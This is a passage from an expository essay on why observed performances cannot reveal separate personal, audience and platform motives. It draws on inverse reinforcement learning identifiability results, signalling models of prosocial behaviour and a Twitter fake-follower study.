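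Economists infer preferences largely to predict what will happen when incentives change. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The tax had varied too little to show how Danes behaved when it was lower, so Gillingham and colleagues estimated what Danes wanted from their cars under the high tax and used those estimates to predict the effects of lower taxes. This method depends on separating the desire for a car from the tax's effect on its price. Unlike a tax rate, which anyone can look up, the rewards that a creator expects from an audience and a ranking system are mostly in her head.

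## Why performances alone cannot be split into three rewards

To know what the treehouse builder would do with no one watching, an observer has to divide her inferred preference for builds, +1.5, into personal, audience and platform components. The observer cannot work out this division from the builder's videos alone, even with thousands of them.

### One total, many divisions

Under the noisy-choice rule, the probability of an option depends only on its total utility and the totals of the alternatives. Take any two functions $g$ and $k$ that assign a number to each option, and use them to change the components:

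$$U'_{\text{personal}} = U_{\text{personal}} + g, \qquad U'_{\text{audience}} = U_{\text{audience}} + k, \qquad U'_{\text{platform}} = U_{\text{platform}} - g - k$$

The changes cancel in the sum, so every option keeps the same total utility and probability. The same is true for a creator who plans many videos ahead, because $Q$, the value of an action including its consequences, also depends only on the total reward at each step.

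The builder's components are −1, 1.5 and 1. Someone who loves building treehouses and is indifferent to viewers and money would have 1.5, 0 and 0. A shy enthusiast might have 4, −2.5 and 0, because she adores the work but hates being watched. All three women would make builds in 82% of their videos.

A quantity is *identifiable* if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it uniquely. The total difference in utility between a build and a repair is identifiable from the videos, but its three components are not, because the videos give only one number, the log-odds, for three unknowns. A wider choice of jobs would not help. With ten kinds of job, the videos would give nine differences in utility, but the observer would need 27, nine for each reward.

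An observer with prior beliefs about the components can still calculate a division, but it will come entirely from those beliefs. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, an essay on inferring preferences, points out that when two theories make identical predictions, no data will change their relative probability. An observer who starts out thinking that the builder is three times as likely to be a pure enthusiast as a shy one will still think so after 10,000 videos.

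### Limits on the total

Even the total reward is only partly identifiable. Adding a constant to every reward does not change behaviour, and neither does multiplying every reward by the same positive number if the performer always takes the best option. Under the noisy-choice rule, scaling up the rewards makes choices more consistent, so behaviour does fix the scale, in units of the noise. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the ambiguity from such shifts and rescalings *representational* unidentifiability and consider it superficial, like the choice between dollars and cents. They distinguish it from *experimental* unidentifiability, where rewards that really differ produce the same behaviour in the environment the observer has watched.

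The standard example is *reward shaping*, which includes changes like the one that turned the creator's pleasure in having followers into pleasure in making the videos that attract them. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) that any change to the reward other than shaping and rescaling may alter the optimal policy, unless one assumes more about the environment.

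Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out how much freedom remains when people follow the noisy-choice rule. Choose any function $v$ that assigns a value to each state. Exactly one reward then produces the observed policy $\pi$ and makes $v(s)$ the value of being in state $s$:

$$r(s,a) = \ln \pi(a\mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

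The observed policy gives no information about $v$, so there are as many possible rewards as there are choices of $v$. Counting gives the same result. Suppose an observer distinguishes 10 sizes of following and 4 kinds of video. The reward then consists of 40 numbers, but the policy supplies only 30 independent ones, because the four probabilities for each size of following must add up to one. Ten numbers remain undetermined however much footage the observer collects.

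*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this result to continuous states and actions. It also covers situations that never arise in the data, where the reward can be anything. This is a serious gap for anyone who relies on published videos, which never show what a creator does with the camera off.

An observer also cannot tell why a creator's choices vary. When the builder mends a gutter in 18% of her videos, she may have felt like mending gutters on those days, or she may like variety. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that the standard models of these two explanations predict identical behaviour.

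### What a second environment adds

An observer can rule out many of the possible splits by also watching the creator somewhere her actions have different consequences, such as a platform where builds bring no extra followers.

Cao and colleagues consider two people who share a reward but live in different environments or discount the future differently. Each person's behaviour gives an equation for $r$ like the one above. Setting the two equations equal removes the unknown reward and leaves

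$$v_1(s) - \gamma_1 \sum_{s'} p_1(s'\mid s,a)\,v_1(s') - v_2(s) + \gamma_2 \sum_{s'} p_2(s'\mid s,a)\,v_2(s') = \ln\frac{\pi_2(a\mid s)}{\pi_1(a\mid s)}$$

for every state and action. The only unknowns are the two value functions, $v_1$ and $v_2$. If the environments differ enough for these equations to fix one value function up to a constant, they also fix the reward up to a constant.

*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a test for "differ enough" that a computer can run. With $n$ states there are $2n$ unknown values, and one degree of freedom always remains because adding a constant to the reward has no effect. The observer can therefore recover the reward up to a constant if and only if the system's *rank*, the number of independent equations in it, is $2n - 1$. In 100 randomly generated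 trials with 18 states, the rank was always the required 35.

Amin and Singh go further and let the experimenter design the environments. In the most powerful version of their method, the experimenter first finds the states that the person likes best and least by offering choices between pairs of states. The experimenter then offers a choice between each other state and a gamble between the best and the worst, and adjusts the odds until the person is indifferent. For example, a creator might have to choose between mending a gutter for certain and a gamble with a 60% chance of her favourite job and a 40% chance of her least favourite. The number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states, because each experiment can test many states at once. Amin and Singh admit that this much control is unrealistic.

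Rolland and colleagues show that no number of environments allows full recovery of the reward if part of the state changes regardless of what anyone does. For a creator, the football season might be an example. She may be happier while it lasts, but none of her choices can lengthen it, so we cannot infer from her choices how much happier she is. This gap is fairly harmless because the extra happiness is the same whichever option she chooses, so it doesn't affect what she does.

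All these results concern a single reward that stays the same while the consequences of actions change, and they recover one number for each state and action. If the state includes views, an observer might learn that 25,000 more views are worth 2.5 to the builder, but that figure combines admiration and income, and any split between them fits both environments. If the state leaves views out, a change in the audience changes the reward, and the theorems no longer apply. Separating the components requires changes that affect only one of them, or that affect them in known and different proportions.

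### Changing the regime

Suppose the platform component of 1 consists entirely of extra pay for builds. The platform then stops paying creators but shows their videos to as many people as before. The builder's total preference for builds falls from 1.5 to 0.5, and she now chooses a build 62% of the time. The log-odds of her choosing a build have fallen by 1.0, which equals the platform component.

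Next, suppose she works with no prospect of anyone seeing a recording. She chooses a build 27% of the time, so the log-odds are −1. The further fall of 1.5 is the audience component, and the −1 that remains is personal. The same changes of regime would also distinguish her from the two women who had matched her exactly:

| Probability of a build | Paid and seen | Unpaid but seen | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
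| The builder (−1, 1.5, 1) | 82% | 62% | 27% |
| The pure enthusiast (1.5, 0, 0) | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| The shy enthusiast (4, −2.5, 0) | 82% | 82% | 98% |

To see when this works in general, write $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$ for the personal, audience and platform components of the difference between a build and a repair under the original regime. In regime $k$, let $x_k$ be the fraction of the audience component that remains and $y_k$ the fraction of the platform component. The log-odds are then

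$$L_k = d_1 + x_k\, d_2 + y_k\, d_3$$

and the builder's three regimes give

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1.5 \\ 0.5 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} d_1 \\ d_2 \\ d_3 \end{pmatrix}$$

The observer can recover all three components if and only if this matrix has rank 3, which means that no column is a weighted sum of the others. Otherwise, some change to the components cancels out in every regime, and the observer cannot detect it from behaviour. At least three regimes are needed, but even a hundred are too few if attention and pay always rise and fall together. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) gives a similar condition for teaching rewards to machines, where what a learner can identify depends on which differences in features the environments make possible.

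Meeting the rank condition does not guarantee a useful estimate. Suppose the observer has 100 videos from each regime. If the platform abolishes pay, a 95% interval for the platform component runs from about 0.35 to 1.65. If it cuts pay by only 10%, the rank is the same, but the interval runs from about −6 to 8, because the observer has to multiply both a tiny change in the log-odds and its statistical error by ten. Cao and colleagues similarly warn that their theorem needs environments that differ clearly as well as technically.

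Under this condition, the observer does not need to see what the builder does without an audience. An unpaid regime in which the audience component is half as large is enough. Her log-odds there would be −0.25, and extending the line to no audience gives the correct personal component of −1. But the observer must know that the audience component has halved, and halving the audience may not halve its value to her. Srinivasan's finding that posting responds less and less to additional attention suggests that it often won't. If half the audience still gives her 90% of the satisfaction, her log-odds are 0.35. An observer who assumes a straight line will then estimate the personal component at +0.2 and wrongly conclude that she likes builds.

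The consistency of choices may also change between regimes. Rawat and Rust explain that choice probabilities depend on values divided by the scale of the noise. If the builder thinks less about her choices once nobody pays her, and the noise doubles, her log-odds fall to 0.25 instead of 0.5. An observer who assumes constant noise will then overestimate the platform component as 1.25.

### When one change affects two components

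The calculation for the platform component held the audience component fixed when pay ended. But a platform that stops paying for a video is likely to stop recommending it too. If losing distribution also halves the audience component, from 1.5 to 0.75, the builder's log-odds are −1 + 0.75 = −0.25, and she chooses a build 44% of the time.

An observer who thinks that only the platform component has changed will attribute the whole fall from 1.5 to −0.25 to that component, estimating it as 1.75 when it is really 1. If he also knows her choices in the unseen regime, he will estimate the audience component as 0.75, half its true size. He will get the personal component right, because that estimate comes directly from those choices, but he will think she cares more about money than admiration when the opposite is true.

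His matrix has rank 3, so checking its rank would not reveal the mistake. In the second row, he entered 1 for the audience component when it should be 0.5. He could correct this if he knew how much the audience component had shrunk, but he can't work that out from her choices under these regimes.

### Pay that follows views

Many creators earn money in proportion to their views, which makes admiration and income especially hard to separate. Suppose each thousand views brings the builder admiration worth 0.06 and income worth 0.04, and a build gets 25,000 more views than a repair. These figures give her usual components of 1.5 and 1. If the extra views halve, both components halve, and if the views disappear, so do both components. In the matrix for these regimes, the audience and platform columns are identical:

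$$\begin{pmatrix} 1.5 \\ 0.25 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} d_1 \\ d_2 \\ d_3 \end{pmatrix}$$

The rank is only 2, so the observer can work out that the personal component is −1 and that the other two add up to 2.5, but cannot tell how the 2.5 is split between them. Statisticians call this problem *collinearity*. More variation in views would not solve it, because the pay would vary with them.

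A change in the pay *rate* would help the observer isolate the value of income, as long as views stayed the same. If the platform halved the rate, the builder's log-odds would fall by 0.5, and the observer could conclude that the income had been worth 1. Differences in advertising rates between countries, like those that led Huong Raty to aim at foreign viewers, could also help, although a creator might find foreign admirers more flattering. A change in advertising rules is a less reliable test if the extra ads drive viewers away, as Kerkhof suggests they did on YouTube, because it then changes the audience as well as the income.

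### Beliefs and tastes that change

A regime affects a creator's choices only through what she believes about it. If a platform quietly halves the extra views that builds attract, she may go on making builds 82% of the time until she notices. An observer with the real view counts will see her extra views fall from 25,000 to 12,500 while her behaviour stays the same, and will conclude that she places no value on views and likes builds by 1.5.

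Announcing the change would help, but the observer still would not know what the creator had expected before it. A creator who thinks applause is unlikely but would value it highly can have the same audience component as one who expects applause and enjoys it mildly. The observer could therefore measure the audience component perfectly and still not know how much the creator likes applause.

The personal component can also change while the observer waits for a new regime. Suppose the platform ends pay after a year, and by then the builder's dislike of builds has shrunk to 0.5, perhaps through practice or audience capture. Her log-odds without pay are 1.0, so the observer sees a fall of only 0.5 and underestimates the platform component by half. If her tastes could differ in every regime, each new regime would add an unknown as well as an equation, and the observer would never have enough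 equations.

Rolland and colleagues suggest watching one person adapt to a changing environment instead of several people in different environments, but they specify that the reward must stay fixed. One way to check this is to restore the old regime. If the platform starts paying again and the builder now chooses builds 88% of the time instead of 82%, her tastes have probably changed, and comparing the 88% with her unpaid choices just before payment resumed gives the correct 1.0. Another is to randomly assign similar creators to different regimes at the same time, as the Kenyan news site did with its writers. This accounts for changes that would have happened anyway, but it measures differences between groups and does not separate any one creator's motives.

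### Performers who may be irrational

So far, the observer has known how people turn rewards into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who does not. They describe a person by a reward and a *planner*, the process that turns the reward into behaviour, including any biases and mistakes. Their first theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward. The proof takes one line, because a planner can produce the observed behaviour whatever the reward is.

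Even the three-regime calculation fails for this reason. Suppose the builder's components are really +1, −1.5 and −1, so that she likes builds and hates both admiration and money, but she tends to choose what is worse for her, with probabilities proportional to $\exp(-U)$ instead of $\exp(U)$. The two minus signs cancel, and she chooses builds 82%, 62% and 27% of the time in the three regimes, exactly as before. Adding more regimes would not reveal this, because the signs would cancel in those too.

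Preferring simpler descriptions of a person hardly helps an observer rule out this one, ridiculous as it is. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity as the length of the shortest computer program that describes both planner and reward. Reversing the sign of both adds almost nothing to the program, so the sensible description is hardly simpler than its opposite. Some absurd descriptions, such as "she wants nothing and just behaves like this" or "she wants to do exactly what she does", are about as short as any can be.

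They also argue that a realistic description is probably longer than these, because it would have to specify, for example, how strongly an irrelevant number influences what someone will pay for chocolate and why the influence is weaker for wine. They offer this as a conjecture with mostly qualitative support. The formal results also depend on choosing a "reasonable" programming language, since one could invent a language in which the sensible description was the shortest.

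They conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about people's rewards or rationality that observation alone cannot supply. Some are easy to accept. Assuming that the builder prefers more money to less rules out the version of her with every sign reversed, but it leaves subtler possibilities open. If she always overestimates how much viewers will admire a treehouse, or loses her judgement and takes the flashiest job whenever a camera is running, her choices will look like those of someone who cares more about her audience. The observer has to decide which of these habits to call mistakes and which to call preferences.

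### What an observer can still learn

An observer who accepts some modest assumptions can learn a good deal, including the total effect of a change of regime, without fully dividing the reward. When the builder loses both pay and distribution, the fall of 1.75 correctly measures how the change affected her choices, although it is a bad estimate of the platform component. A platform considering the same change for similar creators may not need to know more.

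An observer can also sometimes predict behavior under a new regime without identifying the reward. The observer who could not separate admiration from pay per view still knows that together they are worth 0.1 per thousand views. He can correctly predict that the builder will choose builds half the time if they bring 10,000 extra views, provided the pay rate stays the same. Rolland and colleagues give a general test: a prediction is safe if watching someone in the new environment would reveal nothing more about the reward. In a simulated grid with wind, they could not identify the reward from any number of experts, but after watching four experts under different wind patterns, they could train an agent to act optimally under other patterns.

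*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) takes a similarly practical approach. It studies a "follower" who responds to a "leader", much as a creator responds to a platform. One fixed pair of strategies may not reveal the follower's exact reward, so the paper seeks a reward that leads to roughly the same responses.

The observer could also use bounds on the other components. If surveys or experiments suggested that the audience and platform components together were worth between 2 and 3, the builder's total of 1.5 would put her personal component between −1.5 and −0.5. The observer could then be confident that she dislikes builds without knowing exactly how much. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) applies similar reasoning to demonstrators who make mistakes. It assumes limits on how far each one falls short of the best behaviour and works with the set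 of rewards that fit those limits. Amin and Singh likewise keep every reward consistent with the experiments so far, and this set can only shrink as they add more.

The observer can sometimes learn the sign of the personal component from performances alone if he knows which way the outside pressures push. If another creator works under the original regime, where viewers and the platform both favour builds, but makes builds only 30% of the time, her total preference for builds is about −0.85. Since viewers and pay can only have raised that figure, she must personally prefer repairs by at least 0.85. Like the job candidates whose answers didn't suit the job, she reveals her own preference by acting against the outside pressures.

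The first builder usually goes along with the pressure, so her original videos show only that her personal preference for builds is at most 1.5. This limit falls to 0.5 when the platform stops paying, and to −0.25 when she also loses distribution. The negative limit shows that she prefers repairs, even though she made every choice for a video. The loss of distribution led the observer to misjudge the platform component, but he can still use it to find the sign of her personal preference, because he only has to assume that the remaining viewers do not push her towards repairs and that her own tastes have not changed.

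## Why a performance reveals less as more depends on it

An observer who has seen only one of a creator's videos can't compare how she acts under different rewards. He can only compare her with other people in the same position, and how much he learns depends on how those people differ. He can tell a lot about what she enjoys from what she does if they differ mainly in their tastes, but much less if they differ mainly in how they respond to viewers and pay. Differences in how people respond to viewers and pay matter more as the rewards grow.

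Pressure to perform makes a recording less informative when it affects some people more than others. If every cook peeled cassava at half her usual speed on camera, an observer who knew this could double the speed in any video to find the cook's usual speed. But if some cooks slow down a lot and others not at all, the observer can't tell whether a slow peeler always works slowly or is slowing down for the camera.

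### Discounting a good deed

In 2006 the economists Bénabou and Tirole, in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, modelled how people judge good deeds such as volunteering and giving blood. Suppose that some creators film themselves clearing litter from a river. In a simple version of the model, the hours $a$ that a creator works each month are

$$a = n + y\,w + r$$

Here $n$ is the number of hours she would work for the sake of the river, $y$ is the rate of pay, $w$ is the number of extra hours she works per unit of pay, and $r$ is the number of hours she adds because viewers will think better of her. Someone who knows only her total hours can't tell how many she works for each reason.

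Suppose for now that $r$ is the same for everyone. An observer can then subtract the average creator's hours, but he has to guess how much of any excess comes from love of the river and how much from love of money. If $n$ and $w$ are unrelated and both follow bell curves (normal distributions), the fraction he should credit to $n$ is

$$\frac{\sigma_n^2}{\sigma_n^2 + y^2\sigma_w^2}$$

where $\sigma_n^2$ and $\sigma_w^2$ are the variances, which measure how much people differ in each respect. Take a creator who works two hours more than average, and let the two variances be equal. If nobody is paying her, the observer can credit her with two extra hours of devotion to the river. At a pay rate of 1 he should credit her with one hour, and at a rate of 2 with only 0.4. This puts a number on Kelley's discounting principle.

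The discount also gives people less reason to do things for show, because those things impress viewers less. Suppose the average creator has $n = 5$ and $w = 1$, and the wish to impress viewers adds 4 hours when they credit every extra hour in full. Without pay, she works 9 hours. At a pay rate of 1, the money adds an hour, but viewers now credit only half of any excess, so the wish to impress them adds 2 hours instead of 4 and she works 8. Pay has to reach almost 4 before she works as much as she did unpaid.

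Bénabou and Tirole cite an experiment by Mellström and Johannesson that fits this pattern. Among women asked to join a blood-donor programme, 52% agreed without payment, 30% agreed when offered about $7, and 53% agreed when they could give the money to a cancer charity. The figures for men were 28%, 37% and 33%, and the rise with payment was not statistically significant. The model can explain the difference between the sexes if women care more than men about seeming compassionate, which Bénabou and Tirole find plausible but do not establish. The experiment counted volunteers but did not measure what anyone concluded about them, so it is evidence that payment can make a good deed less appealing to the person doing it, and only indirect evidence about how well observers can infer motives from the deed.

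### When some people are vainer than others

In reality people care about their image to different degrees, so $r$ varies too. A creator may work long hours because she loves the river or because she loves applause. The second explanation becomes more plausible as her audience grows, so observers give less weight to what she does. Bénabou and Tirole calculate that once publicity is high, making a deed eight times as visible only about doubles the effort people add for their image, and cuts the weight observers should put on the deed to about a quarter.

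Voting in Switzerland gives some idea of how much of a visible act can be for show. Patricia Funk, whose work Bénabou and Tirole describe, studied the introduction of postal voting, which made voting easier but also hid who had voted. Overall turnout did not rise, and in small communes it fell. Some villagers had apparently been going to the polls partly so that their neighbours would see them there, so their turnout had reflected concern about the neighbours' opinion as well as civic spirit.

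### Natural action and gaming ability

People also differ in how good they are at winning favourable attention and how far they will go to get it. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, combine both in a single quantity, *gaming ability*. Their term *natural action* means what a person would do if they did not care how others interpreted it. In their model, as the stakes rise, an observer learns more from people's actions about their gaming ability and less about their natural action.

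A stripped-down version shows why. Let each person's action be

$$a = n + k\,g$$

where $n$ is the natural action, $g$ is gaming ability, and $k$ is how strongly the situation brings gaming out. If $n$ and $g$ are unrelated and each has a variance of 1, the action has a variance of $1 + k^2$, and the share of it due to the natural action is

$$\frac{1}{1+k^2}$$

This is the same discount as in the river example, with $k$ in place of the pay rate. The share is 1 when $k = 0$, 0.5 when $k = 1$ and 0.2 when $k = 2$. At $k = 2$, an observer trying to hire the keenest cook from their cooking videos would mostly be picking the best self-promoter. His typical error in guessing how keen a cook is would be 0.89, compared with 1 if he ignored the videos and assumed that every cook was average. More videos by the same cooks would not help him, since each would contain the same mixture. The same videos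 would be more useful to a marketing agency looking for self-promoters.

The example treats $k$ as given, but in the full model it depends partly on the audience. Let $\beta$ be how much viewers raise their estimate of the natural action for each extra unit of action, and let $m$ be the stakes. In Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, $k = m\beta$, because gaming is worthwhile only if it impresses somebody. But the more people game, the less impressed viewers should be. With the variances used here, the two sides are in balance when

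$$\beta = \frac{1}{1 + m^2\beta^2}$$

The table gives the solution for three levels of stakes. In the last column, viewers take every action at face value, so $\beta$ stays at 1.

| Stakes $m$ | Weight $\beta$ | $k = m\beta$ | Share due to natural action | Share if viewers never discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.01 |

Sceptical viewers therefore limit how much information performances lose. When the stakes rise from 2 to 10, $k$ only doubles, because each bit of gaming brings a smaller reward. With gullible viewers, $k$ would rise fivefold, and performances would carry almost no information about what people naturally do.

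An observer could judge more accurately by committing in advance to give the performance even less weight. In Frankel and Kartik's example with stakes of 1, viewers who simply respond to the evidence settle on a weight of about 0.68, but a weight of about 0.59 would produce better judgements because it would discourage gaming. This commitment is hard to keep because once people game less, their actions become more trustworthy, and viewers responding to the evidence would raise the weight to about 0.74. A platform can write a fixed weight into its ranking software, but a million viewers can hardly agree to hold to one.

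*Muddled Information* also shows that letting more observers see people's actions can leave the existing observers knowing less. Suppose a woman posts cooking videos for her friends, and the stakes are 2. Then potential sponsors begin to follow the channel, and the stakes rise to 10. Her friends still see every video, but the share of what they see that reflects her natural cooking falls from 0.5 to 0.2. New observers have this effect only if the performer knows about them and cares what they think. A researcher who downloads the videos ten years later doesn't make them less informative, but the videos he gets are as muddled as the ones her friends saw.

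### Publicity and public opinion

So far, an observer could still learn what people like on average by taking the average action of a large crowd and subtracting the average amount of gaming, since individual differences would cancel out. But he would need to know the average amount of gaming. Ali and Bénabou (2020), in *Image versus Information*, study the case where nobody knows it because the importance of image in a society changes in ways that are hard to predict. Even after watching millions of people, the observer is then left with some doubt about what they value.

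Ali and Bénabou model an authority that wants people to behave well and also wants to learn from their behaviour. Suppose a foundation is deciding whether to pay for a park and looks at how many residents volunteer to help. If it publishes the volunteers' names, more people will probably volunteer, but the foundation will find it harder to tell whether they want a park or want their names on the list. It could then spend its money on the wrong thing, so it should stop short of full publicity even though publishing the names is free in the model. Ali and Bénabou find that the case for privacy is generally stronger in a society that is changing quickly, where there is more to learn.

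What people do (the *descriptive norm*) can differ for years from what they value (the *prescriptive norm*) when they fear stigma, and laws based on visible behaviour will then lag behind opinion. Someone who studies public video as a record of popular taste could be misled in the same way. A sudden fashion for filming acts of kindness could mean that people have become kinder, or that seeming kind has become more valuable, and a larger sample would not show which explanation is right.

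### Acts that go against the pressure

High stakes make a few performances very revealing, but an observer learns less from the average one. The job candidates who gave answers that didn't suit the job revealed more about themselves than they would have in a casual chat. But in the earlier calculation, only about 19% of candidates gave such an answer. Across all candidates, the listener's best guess would be right about 66% of the time when the job was at stake and 80% of the time when it wasn't.

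Doing something at a loss is a less reliable sign of passion than it seems. Bénabou and Tirole show that people suspect different motives depending on whether an act loses or makes money. If a creator turns down work at $30 an hour to clear litter from a river, nobody can accuse her of greed if she earns $20 an hour, but they can if she earns $40. Her willingness to take a loss might still show only that she cares little about money, perhaps because she has plenty. In the version of the model above, a net loss obscures the evidence about her love of the river exactly as much as a net gain of the same size, so the evidence is clearest when she neither gains nor loses money overall. If she films her sacrifice, viewers may also suspect that she made it for their benefit.

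Anonymous giving avoids that suspicion, which is presumably why people admire it. It is also rare, typically making up less than 1% of donations according to studies that Bénabou and Tirole cite, and it is hard to show on YouTube. A creator can instead try to look as though she doesn't care what viewers think, but this can also be a display. Feltovich et al. (2002) call it *countersignalling*: people with other evidence in their favour can show confidence by leaving out the signals that more ordinary people need. For example, a famous chef may film himself making toast. Feltovich et al. find that countersignalling makes observers' estimates of quality less efficient, so an unpolished video is not necessarily more candid.

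Sometimes everyone exaggerates and observers still lose no information. Frankel and Kartik describe a classic case, going back to the economist Michael Spence, in which people differ in only one respect and those with more of the valued quality find the signal easier to produce. If cooks differed only in how much they enjoyed cooking, and the keenest found elaborate dishes least tiresome, they might all make fussier food on camera than at home. The keenest would still make the fussiest food, so viewers could infer how much each cook enjoyed cooking from the dish. The information is lost only when cooks also differ in something else, such as their appetite for attention.

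A strong performance can even be evidence *against* the quality it displays. Frankel and Kartik suggest that sellers who pay for fake reviews may also be the ones who cut corners on their products. In the simplified example, suppose that $n$ and $g$ have a correlation of −0.8, so that the best gamers tend to have the lowest natural actions. If $k$ is 5, observed actions explain half the variation in natural actions, but a larger observed action predicts a lower natural one. Viewers who understood this would stop rewarding the action, but a ranking system that counted only clicks might continue to reward it.

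### Evidence from real audiences

The theory depends on people responding differently to the same reward. The Kenyan writers responded differently when their pay began to depend on clicks, and Twitter users probably did too when they received more likes.

Bursztyn, Egorov and Jensen (2018) show that the same public behaviour can have different motives. In a field experiment in two very different high school settings, they offered students a package to prepare for the SAT, an American college entrance test. Peer pressure reduced take-up by almost the same amount in both, but students wanted to hide effort in one setting and low ability in the other. Comparing only the sign-up rates would not have shown this difference, which the researchers could detect because they had designed the experiment to do so.

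There is also some practical evidence that accounting for gaming is worthwhile. Frankel and Kartik mention work by Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, who estimated decision rules for people who manipulate their data and demonstrated the method's value in a field experiment.

A more direct test of the muddling would record the same people at several levels of reward and also measure what each does when nothing depends on it. If the theory is right, the link between public and private behaviour should weaken as the reward rises. The private behaviour is hard to measure because the researcher becomes an audience if people know they are being studied.

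## Attempts to estimate performers' separate motives

Creators' private behaviour is hard to observe, so some researchers have tried to separate their motives using only public behaviour. They write a utility function with a term for each motive, model how posting changes a person's audience, and search for the parameter values that make the observed behaviour most likely. Economists call the result a *structural* estimate. It gives a number for each motive, but these numbers depend partly on the researchers' assumptions because public behaviour alone cannot identify the motives separately.

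### A hundred fake followers

Toubia and Stephen, in *Intrinsic versus Image-Related Motivations in Social Media*, studied two motives, which they call intrinsic and image-related, among Twitter users who had no apparent financial reason to tweet. The intrinsic motive is the pleasure of telling people things, which they assume never shrinks as the audience grows. The image-related motive is the wish for stature, with stature measured by a user's number of followers.

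After a sudden gain in followers, someone who enjoys broadcasting should post more because they have a larger audience, but someone who tweets to attract followers should post less, provided that each new follower matters less to them than the one before.

To test this, Toubia and Stephen tracked 2,493 randomly chosen users for 160 days from September 2009. They picked 100 of the 1,355 who had recently been active and had 100 fake accounts follow each of them over 50 days, at a rate of one to five a day. The fake accounts had photographs and tweeted regularly. Some users refused or blocked them, but the median user in this group ended up with 85 more followers than the median among the other active users.

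On average, the effect was too small to distinguish from chance. About 41% of users with fake followers tweeted more often afterwards than before, compared with 34% of the others (p = 0.19). Toubia and Stephen then divided the users into five groups by how many followers they had at the start:

| Followers at the start | Tweeted more: fake followers added | Tweeted more: none added | Tweeted less: fake followers added | Tweeted less: none added |
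|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–12 | 29% | 21% | 24% | 19% |
| 13–26 | 63% | 35% | 16% | 37% |
| 27–61 | 56% | 37% | 28% | 43% |
| 62–245 | 20% | 45% | 70% | 47% |
| 246 or more | 40% | 38% | 50% | 57% |

The second group became more active and the fourth less active, while the differences in the other three were not statistically significant. Toubia and Stephen conclude that people in the second group were motivated mainly by the pleasure of broadcasting, and those in the fourth by the wish for stature. They suggest that people in the first group hardly used Twitter, and that people in the fifth, who averaged over a thousand followers, may not have noticed another hundred.

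The groups are small. The 63% is 12 of 19 people, and the 20% is 4 of 20. Neither result would remain statistically significant after a standard correction for comparing five groups. The difference between them is more convincing, because by a rough calculation, chance would produce a difference that large between some pair of groups only about one time in a hundred. An average could also plausibly hide such differences, since Mummalaneni and colleagues also found that responses varied widely.

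The fourth group's decline could have other causes. Toubia and Stephen consider whether these users had been posting for close friends and disliked having a wider audience, but think this unlikely because the group already averaged about 126 followers. Alternatively, the steady stream of unfamiliar followers may have looked suspicious, as six friendly comments apparently did on Reddit, but that would not explain why the second group tweeted more.

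### From tweets to utilities

Toubia and Stephen next fitted a dynamic discrete choice model to the users who had received the fake followers. The state $s$ is a user's number of followers. Each day the user decides whether to post ($p = 1$ or $0$) and whether to follow anybody new ($n = 1$ or $0$), which makes four possible actions. The utility of a day is

$$u = \underbrace{\theta_1(1+s)^{\theta_2}}_{\text{image}} + \underbrace{p\,\theta_3(1+s)^{\theta_4}}_{\text{"intrinsic"}} + \theta_5\, n + \theta_6\, p$$

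The image term is the pleasure of having followers, which a user gets every day, even without posting. The "intrinsic" term counts only on days when the user posts. The last two terms are deductions for following someone and for posting.

Users in the model also think ahead, so the model must include how likely their actions are to change their follower counts. Toubia and Stephen took these probabilities directly from the data. On days when users followed nobody new, they gained an average of 0.197 followers if they posted and 0.022 if they did not. On days when they followed somebody new, the figures were 1.209 and 0.487. The model discounts the future by a factor of 0.995 a day, so a benefit that recurs every day is worth 200 times as much as the same benefit received once.

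With the average estimates from the 2011 working paper, the formula becomes

$$u = 0.309\,(1+s)^{0.329} + p\,\big[0.690\,(1+s)^{0.265} - 5.075\big] - 5.008\, n$$

For a user with 109 followers, the median in the fourth group, having those followers is worth 1.45 a day. Posting adds 2.40 but takes away 5.08, so tweeting usually leaves the user worse off that day. In the model, the user tweets anyway because tweets may bring new followers and because how much the user feels like posting varies randomly.

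In the model, the "intrinsic" term accounts for only 25% of the pleasure a user gets from the two terms on average, and 13% for the median user. The published 2013 version, *Intrinsic vs. Image-Related Utility in Social Media*, also concludes that image-related utility is larger for most users.

The image term is larger in total mainly because users receive it every day but post on only about a quarter of days, so its size doesn't show that most tweets are attempts to gain stature. On any day she posts, the user with 109 followers gets more from the "intrinsic" term. If she never tweeted again and kept her followers, image would supply 100% of her utility even though it motivated no tweets.

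Toubia and Stephen also estimated how often people would post if posting no longer affected anyone's follower count, which is a better measure of how much the wish for followers drives posting. The predicted share of days with a post fell by an average of 5 percentage points, from about 26%, so in the model roughly four-fifths of the posting would continue. They expected ordinary users to post less as the network stabilized, and in a Columbia Business School press release Toubia forecast a "TV–like Twitter".

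### "Intrinsic" utility that needs an audience

The tweets that would continue in the counterfactual are not necessarily ones people would write for themselves. Users keep their existing followers, and what Toubia and Stephen call intrinsic utility grows with the number of followers, so it is not the personal part of a user's motivation.

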